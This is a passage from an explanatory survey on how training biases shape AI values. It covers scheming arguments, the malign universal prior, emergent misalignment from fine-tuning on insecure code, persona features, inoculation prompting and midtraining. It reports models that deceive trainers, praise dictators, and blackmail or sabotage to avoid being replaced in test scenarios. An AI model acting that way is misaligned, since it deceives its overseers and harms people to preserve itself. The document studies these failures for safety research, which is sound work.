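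Carlsmith roughly compares the extra computation scheming requires with the parameters it might save. If a network can perform 10,000 sequential steps on each input and a schemer uses ten of them to decide to behave well, scheming takes 0.1% of its sequential computation. Even if the intended goal required a million extra parameters, they would make up only 0.0001% of a trillion-parameter model. He concludes that scheming's disadvantage in speed probably outweighs its advantage in simplicity, though a model might reduce that disadvantage by doing the extra reasoning in parallel or storing its conclusion.

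The free energy formula supports the same conclusion, if one accepts its Bayesian idealisation. Suppose the intended goal needs 50 extra parameters and each adds 1/2 to the learning coefficient λ. After a trillion examples, the penalty for this extra complexity is 25 × ln(10¹²), or about 690. The formula multiplies the average loss by the number of examples, so if scheming raised that loss by a billionth, its penalty would be 1,000. A tiny loss of performance could therefore outweigh the advantage of a simpler goal. If the model has computation to spare, though, scheming might not raise the loss at all.

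Hubinger agrees that schemers are slower but doesn't expect this to prevent them, because he thinks a strong preference for speed makes models generalise badly. He cites an experiment on translation models of different sizes, in which the smallest models that could fit the training data had the worst test loss. This is weak evidence about speed in particular, since the smallest model also has the fewest parameters and so is the simplest by another common measure. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* argues that a well-tuned preference for speed can largely prevent the kind of schemer that the simplicity argument predicts. If so, the remaining danger would come mainly from the path training takes, and developers could concentrate on the early stages of training.

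Hubinger thinks the path training takes could also lead to scheming. Early in training, a model may acquire rough goals such as collecting gold coins. Once it understands how its training works, extending those goals into the distant future would give it a reason to behave exactly as its trainers want. He expects this change to be easier for gradient descent than specifying the intended goal correctly. Carlsmith questions whether gradient descent could make this change in small steps that each improve performance.

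### Harmful hypotheses in a universal prior

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised a related worry about Solomonoff's prior in 2016, and Xu develops it further in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Some short programs simulate whole universes with simple laws. Intelligent beings might evolve in one of these universes, realise that somebody elsewhere is making decisions with Solomonoff's prior, and try to influence those decisions. They could do this by outputting correct predictions for as long as necessary, then a false one when it matters.

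Suppose the most direct program for some data takes 1,000 bits. If the harmful program needs 300 bits to simulate a universe and another 500 to locate the output of the beings in it, it is 200 bits shorter and gets 2²⁰⁰ times the weight. The data can't rule it out, because both programs fit the past observations, just as "green" and "grue" both fit the emeralds seen so far. But a different universal programming language could easily add 300 bits to the harmful program alone, making it 100 bits longer than the direct one.

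In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) says he used to object that if Solomonoff's predictor has good reason to think it may be in a simulation, then so do we, and its predictions are not a mistake. He has since partly changed his mind. Critics in the discussion of *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* ask how the simulated beings could anticipate a predictor that needs so much more computation than they have. A defender replies that most problems can be solved by algorithms that differ greatly in efficiency, and accepts that the harmful program would have to use a more efficient one than the predictor does.

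The argument depends on measuring simplicity by program length in a universal language, with no penalty for running time. The resulting prior is uncomputable, so no experiment can measure it directly. Belrose and Pope think neural networks are nothing like this prior, and Carlsmith doubts that such theoretical arguments deserve much weight, if any. In a less exotic version for neural networks, training produces a better learner inside the network, and nobody has chosen that inner learner's goals. This version doesn't require simulated universes, but it requires training to find such a learner.

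### A cruder version of human values

A model could also end up with the wrong values without any deception. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) suppose that the training data specify human values perfectly, so that the aligned solution has the lowest loss. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions. A cruder set might fit the data nearly as well and have a lower λ, and a Bayesian learner would then prefer it until it had seen enough examples.

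A crude version that fits the data more closely stays ahead for longer. In the earlier free energy example, the simpler solution stayed ahead until about 52,000 examples. With a hundredth of the excess loss, it would stay ahead until about 7.6 million. This is a problem for rare but important situations, because a model could handle them terribly and still have a very low average loss.

More data eventually solves this problem, but it may never be enough to distinguish an aligned model from a perfect schemer. Developers can also penalize mistakes in rare situations more heavily by including more of those situations in training, much as random coin positions helped in CoinRun. But Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues warn that compressing a model, for instance to run on a phone, sacrifices accuracy for simplicity and could make the problem worse.

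Researchers can at least estimate λ in trained networks. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment by Carroll and others, in which small Transformers first approached a solution with a lower estimated λ and later moved to a more complex one. This supports the proposed mechanism, although in that experiment the simpler solution generalised and the more complex one memorised. The experiment was about linear regression, so it doesn't show that crude values have a lower λ than good ones.

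### From functions to motives

A more basic objection is that inductive bias describes a network at a much lower level than "scheming" does. Researchers can measure whether a network is biased toward smooth functions or short formulas, but it is unclear what either bias implies about motives.

Belrose and Pope try to connect the two levels. They argue that networks are biased towards functions whose output changes little when the input does, while a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle cues. That is a reasonable starting point, but how abrupt a change is depends on how the network represents its input. If a model already clearly represents that nobody is checking, acting on that could be a simple rule. They also argue that deep networks work like collections of shallow ones, which would make long chains of reasoning difficult, but models can avoid that limit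 by writing out their reasoning.

Belrose and Pope also question whether models have goals in the sense the argument requires. They regard a goal as a way of summarising behaviour, not as a distinct part of the model whose content is set by training. On their view, if a frog always catches flies, there is no fact about whether it is snapping at flies or at small black dots. They put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. But a model will still behave in some particular way outside training, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin. Avoiding talk of goals therefore changes the description of the problem without determining what the model will do in new situations.

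Other accounts start from motives. Mallen (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, expects training to strengthen whichever motives produce rewarded behaviour. A desire for reward, a plan to gain power and a jumble of narrower drives could all produce such behaviour, so the outcome again depends partly on a prior. In a follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen adds that the model leaves out how an AI's motives might change when it reflects on them. In a 2026 post on the persona selection model, Anthropic treats a language model as an actor or author that can play many characters, including the assistant that users talk to. A preference among characters is also an inductive bias, but it has no obvious description length.

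AISI's research agenda includes several attempts to close the gap. One is to find out which optimisers and architectures favour helpful over deceptive behaviour. Another is to test whether estimates of λ during training could predict sudden changes in a model's honesty. A third is to develop a computable prior in the spirit of Occam's razor, so that guarantees could apply to AI systems that people can run.

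AISI also asks for the simplest toy settings in which a failure outside the training data is the most likely outcome. It complains that most current explanations of such failures are made after the fact, whereas a theory should be able to predict them. The explanation of CoinRun has this weakness, because the evidence that "go right" was easier to learn is that the agent learned it.

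## What fine-tuning experiments show about the values models acquire

The explanation of CoinRun would be stronger if someone had also trained an agent to pursue the coin and compared the two solutions. Researchers have done something similar with language models. They fine-tune a trained model on a narrow set of answers that several policies could have produced, then ask it questions that those policies would answer differently.

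The best-known result is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. As Nadaf (2026) describes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, they fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. A model that wrote insecure code but otherwise behaved as before would also have fitted the data.

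Fine-tuning on insecure code produced broad misalignment, but fine-tuning on secure code did not. The misalignment largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, so the flaws in the code can't explain it alone. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

Even the affected models usually gave acceptable answers. Betley and colleagues had a judge model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The models gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% of the time on a list of 48 questions fixed in advance. The security-course control is not fully dependable. When Nadaf fine-tuned a Qwen model with 14 billion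 parameters, the insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the security-course version led to them 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

### Training the solution that models avoid

In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. They then tried to train a model to give bad medical advice without giving misaligned answers to general questions.

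The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of its training data was bad advice, even though the rest was good advice on other subjects, which contradicted a policy of giving bad advice everywhere. The general misalignment disappeared only when the bad advice was diluted so much that the model gave it on fewer than 5% of medical questions.

Researchers trained models to give bad medical advice without becoming broadly misaligned by penalising changes outside medicine. The penalty was the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measured how far the fine-tuned model's output probabilities were from the original model's on other subjects. With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. With a weaker penalty, some models appeared to be misaligned only in medicine, but scaling up their fine-tuned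 weights brought the broad misalignment back.

So a narrow solution exists and the network can represent it. The researchers trained a narrow and a broad version in each of three ways, all of which add a small set of weights to the middle of a 48-layer model and leave the rest alone. They compared the versions in three tests:

- **Size.** They rescaled the added weights to a range of norms and measured the loss on the medical data. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger norm to reach their lowest loss, and that loss was still higher than the broad solutions'.
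- **Stability.** They replaced the added weights x with $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x + \varepsilon y$, where y is noise perpendicular to x. If y is as long as x, this changes the direction of the weights and keeps their size. For any given ε, the loss of the narrow solutions rose more.
- **Reversion.** They took models that had learned the narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training. The models went back to the broad solution.

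This is the most direct test so far of whether a preference for simplicity shapes a model's values, and the broad solution is simpler when measured by weight norm. But the broad solution also fitted the data better, so its smaller norm may not be why training favoured it. A commenter pointed out that the researchers had obtained the narrow solution by adding a penalty, which should not be expected to lower the loss on the medical data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports a related search through 29 learning-rate schedules, none of which gave better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. The experiment with mixed data is therefore the clearest sign of a bias, because the broad policy spread despite evidence against it.

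One of the researchers suggested in the comments that the broad solution fits medical data better because a narrow model needs a filter to recognise medical questions, and the usual loss penalises the filter's rare mistakes heavily. Suppose both models normally give the bad answer a probability of 0.9, which is a loss of 0.11. If the filter misses one question in 50 and the narrow model gives the bad answer to that question a probability of 0.001, the loss on it is 6.9, and the narrow model's average loss more than doubles to 0.24. Another commenter doubted that models would fail to recognise a medical question. A third replied that uncertainty alone would raise the loss, since a model might hedge on a question about jaw pain, which could count as dental. The researchers hadn't tested this explanation.

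The broad solution changes the model's behaviour more than the narrow solution does, even though it changes the weights less. Its KL divergence from the original model was about double the narrow solution's, on both medical and general questions. The claim that training makes the simplest change that fits the data is therefore ambiguous unless we specify whether we mean the change in the weights or in the outputs.

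*Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* proposes that the cause is a limit on how much fine-tuning can change a model. The paper varied the rank of the added weights, which controls how complicated a change they can make. Misalignment was low at small ranks, peaked at around 50 and then fell, as one might expect if a model that can change in more complicated ways can learn a narrow rule. However, the overall rate of misalignment was only about 2%, and two questions accounted for most of the effect.

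### Ready-made characters

One small change to a model's weights can affect both its medical advice and its opinions of Hitler. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) traces this connection to pretraining. To predict text, a model has to represent the many people and fictional characters who appear in it. Fine-tuning on an answer then makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer. Someone who slips flaws into other people's code is more likely than most to be malicious in other ways.

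The same reasoning applies to harmless training data. Betley and colleagues later studied what they call weird generalisation. In one example, cited by Marks and colleagues, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true for part of the nineteenth century. A character living in the nineteenth century would do both, but a general tendency towards malice can't explain this pattern.

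One version of the account treats fine-tuning as Bayesian updating, with each training example as evidence about the character. For example, suppose that when nobody asks for insecure code, a helpful character writes it 1% of the time and the two malicious characters below write it 90% of the time, and that when asked, all three write it 90% of the time.

| Character | Relative weight at first | After five unrequested examples | After five requested examples |
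|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Malicious everywhere | 1/1,000 | 5.9 million | 1/1,000 |
| Malicious only in code | 1/1,000,000 | 5,900 | 1/1,000,000 |

Unrequested flaws quickly rule out the helpful character. Both malicious characters are equally likely to produce them, so the broadly malicious one keeps its initial thousandfold advantage. Requested flaws change nothing, which is roughly what Betley and colleagues found when the flaws were requested for a security course. Real models move only part of the way toward the broadly malicious character, since most of their answers remain acceptable.

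Researchers have looked for such characters inside models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, compared four open models before and after fine-tuning on misaligned data and found that fine-tuning strengthened internal features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm. Strengthening single features directly made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting them in misaligned models brought the rate back close to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

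Nadaf found a similar structure in a model before it was fine-tuned on bad data. He had the model read the same responses after a prompt that called the speaker reckless and after one that called the speaker cautious, and recorded the difference in its internal activations. The differences for four unrelated subjects, including code, overlapped 657 times as much as random directions would. Removing these shared directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the shared directions to the original model raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%.

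This is good evidence that the structure exists before fine-tuning and that broad misalignment depends on it. But removing the structure also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could learn one without the other. All the measurements come from one model.

### Changing the prompt but not the answers

If fine-tuning works by showing a model what kind of character would give the training answers, then a different explanation for the same answers should change what the model learns. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this by adding an instruction to the training data that requests the unwanted trait, then removing the instruction at test time.

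Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never used Spanish afterwards but still often wrote in capitals. In another dataset, half of the answers were in Spanish and half in French. When only the Spanish half included the instruction, the model learned to answer in French.

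The same method, using the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced emergent misalignment in models trained on insecure code, on cheating at tasks, or on unpopular tastes such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still learned the narrow behaviour. An instruction that described subtle errors in code also worked, but a similarly worded one that did not mention errors failed, so the meaning of the instruction matters.

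Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the answers less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model's behaviour in general. They tested this by first teaching a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" then worked about as well as asking for Spanish directly. The effect was weaker in a matching experiment with a character called Alice who writes in capitals, and they couldn't explain why.

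Wichers and colleagues obtained similar results in a concurrent paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). In a small test with eight traits, the degree to which an instruction brought out a trait before training predicted how training would change that trait. If the instruction brought out more of the trait than the training called for, training reduced it. But a suitable instruction can be hard to find. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such prompts often failed to bring out any misalignment, possibly because the models refused harmful requests. The best of ten rewordings asked the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor".

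The method doesn't erase the unwanted trait. Tan and colleagues found that models trained with the instruction could still show broad misalignment when given a test prompt about writing code. The models may have learned to show the trait only in certain contexts, which would resemble Soligo and Turner's narrow solution. The instruction would make that solution easier to learn because it marks exactly when the trait applies, so the model doesn't have to learn to recognize those contexts itself.

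### What the two explanations predict

One explanation is that models learn the broad solution because it takes a smaller or more stable change to the weights. Another is that pretraining made broadly malicious characters more familiar than narrowly malicious ones. Both predict that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects should increase broad misalignment. On the first explanation, this is because learning several separate filters takes a larger or less stable change than learning one. On the second, it is because misconduct in several fields is better evidence of bad character. Nadaf found this increase with four subjects, but the result doesn't favour either explanation because both predict it.

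In their simplest forms, both also predict that misalignment should be equally common whatever the question, since an unconditional rule has no exceptions and a villain would behave badly on every topic. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found instead that fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to the training data. They collected 822 prompts that could have a harmful answer. Using each model as it was before fine-tuning, they measured how far its internal representation of each prompt was from the average for the training prompts. The rank correlation between this distance and the harmfulness of the fine-tuned model's answers averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

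The relation is probably looser for single prompts, because the correlation was calculated from scores averaged within groups of prompts, at the layer where it was strongest. But it is a prediction from measurements made before fine-tuning, the sort of advance warning AISI asks for. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* also reports that misalignment spreads more readily to prompts with a similar structure to the training data.

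Li, Dai and colleagues take their result as evidence against the character explanation. When they told the original models to be evil, the answers were more harmful on average than after fine-tuning on insecure code, and showed no consistent relation to distance. They also dispute an earlier finding that different datasets shift models in one common misaligned direction. The directions for medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical, but those for medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%.

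This counts against a complete switch to one evil character, but less against the idea that fine-tuning strengthens some of a character's traits in some contexts, which is closer to what Vetter and colleagues measured. It is harder to reconcile with Nadaf's finding that code shared most of its structure with the other subjects. However, he looked for that structure in a different model and before any misaligned training, so fine-tuning on code might use only part of it.

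The efficiency explanation can also be stated in terms of parameter volume. If training favoured the broad solution because a large volume of weight settings produced it, the loss should be unusually flat along the directions that change the character. Nadaf found ordinary quadratic curvature along every direction he measured, and the total was about seven times that of a matched random set. The learning coefficient λ doesn't depend on the size of this curvature, so it gives no reason to prefer these directions. The high curvature does fit Soligo and Turner's finding that a small change to the weights has a large effect on behaviour.

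*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) fine-tuned versions of a model saved at different points in pretraining, all on the same insecure code. Some versions became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction of the effect changed repeatedly over the course of pretraining. Parsimony can explain these results only if what counts as simple depends on the model's pretraining. The paper conjectures that the representations behind this kind of generalisation can suddenly break and recover. If so, the characters a model learns in pretraining are less stable than "ready-made" implies.

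One can still call the character explanation a form of parsimony. Marks and colleagues argue that reusing characters is a simple way to fit the fine-tuning data, and that deep learning probably favours such reuse. In the invented example, the broadly malicious character has a code word 10 bits shorter than the one who is malicious only in code. But that difference comes from the people and stories in the pretraining text. If the text were full of kind, reliable people who sabotaged only code, the narrow character would have the shorter code word. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Tice and others in which adding more descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining data made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better.

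So developers can change the language in which a value is "simple". That makes the explanation more useful than an appeal to simplicity alone, though it covers only models that have learned from human text. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its character explains, and expect that much longer training after pretraining could produce goals that belong to no character.

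### Teaching the reasons

Developers usually train a model on examples of good behaviour, but good behaviour can follow from many values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried to control which value a model learns by training it, between pretraining and fine-tuning, on synthetic documents that discuss how it should behave and why.

Researchers trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different documents. One set explained certain cheese preferences by the value of affordability, and the other explained the same preferences by a liking for American things. The researchers then trained both copies on identical conversations with statements such as "I prefer cream cheese over Brie". Afterwards, the first model preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. Training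 on the documents alone had a weaker effect.

The fine-tuning data and the architecture were the same, so the difference came from what the model already knew. The same was true when more pretraining led models to prefer grammatical rules to superficial ones. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports that the documents have to present the behaviour explicitly as a consequence of the value.

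The researchers then tested a more serious case, in which a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and could do harm to prevent this. Documents and fine-tuning together reduced harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Fine-tuning on examples with written-out reasoning, without the documents, reduced them to 48% and 14%. With much more fine-tuning data, this method matched the combined approach on the second model.

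The same study also compared a list of five rules with two longer versions, one that explained the reason for each rule and one that added detailed subrules. Both additions reduced harmful actions. Reasons had the clearest advantage in cases where a model misread its rules to justify harm, for instance by treating its own deletion as an irreversible act that a rule forbids. In one model, the rate of such misreadings fell from 20% to 2% with reasons and to 12% with subrules. But the experiment doesn't show that a large enough set of rules generalises badly.

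Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) ran related experiments on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in *Teaching Claude Why*. Their tests gave the model opportunities to commit blackmail, sabotage research and frame someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Amount of text | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar situations, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar situations, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | about 29 million tokens | about 3% |
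| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of the right action in nearly the same situation had little effect, while training on a small set of conversations in which the model only gave advice almost eliminated the problem. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. These results are hard to explain if models mainly learn which action goes with which situation.

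The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons, however. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes the character Claude should have. Without this step, the rate of harmful actions was 19%. The rewriting could have improved the reasoning in the responses, but it could also have improved them in other ways.

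Other results from the same work fit the character explanation. Sonnet 4 behaved better when the AI in the test scenario was named Claude than when it had another name. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although Kutasov and colleagues had not written the stories to address blackmail.

A model could also learn to reason from whatever principles it receives, without adopting any particular set. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains models to do this. On principles that were not in the training data, the trained versions of five models beat versions that were only prompted to reason this way in 66.8% to 86.9% of paired comparisons. The trained versions also did better on medical and financial principles. These comparisons measure how well answers follow a stated principle, not whether a model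 will act on it when it could gain by doing otherwise.

Reinforcement learning puts stronger pressure on a model than imitating examples does, and it could undo what the model has learned about reasons. The Decoder notes that nobody has tested whether the midtraining method holds up under reinforcement learning. But in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the improvements from training on documents and stories survived later reinforcement learning.
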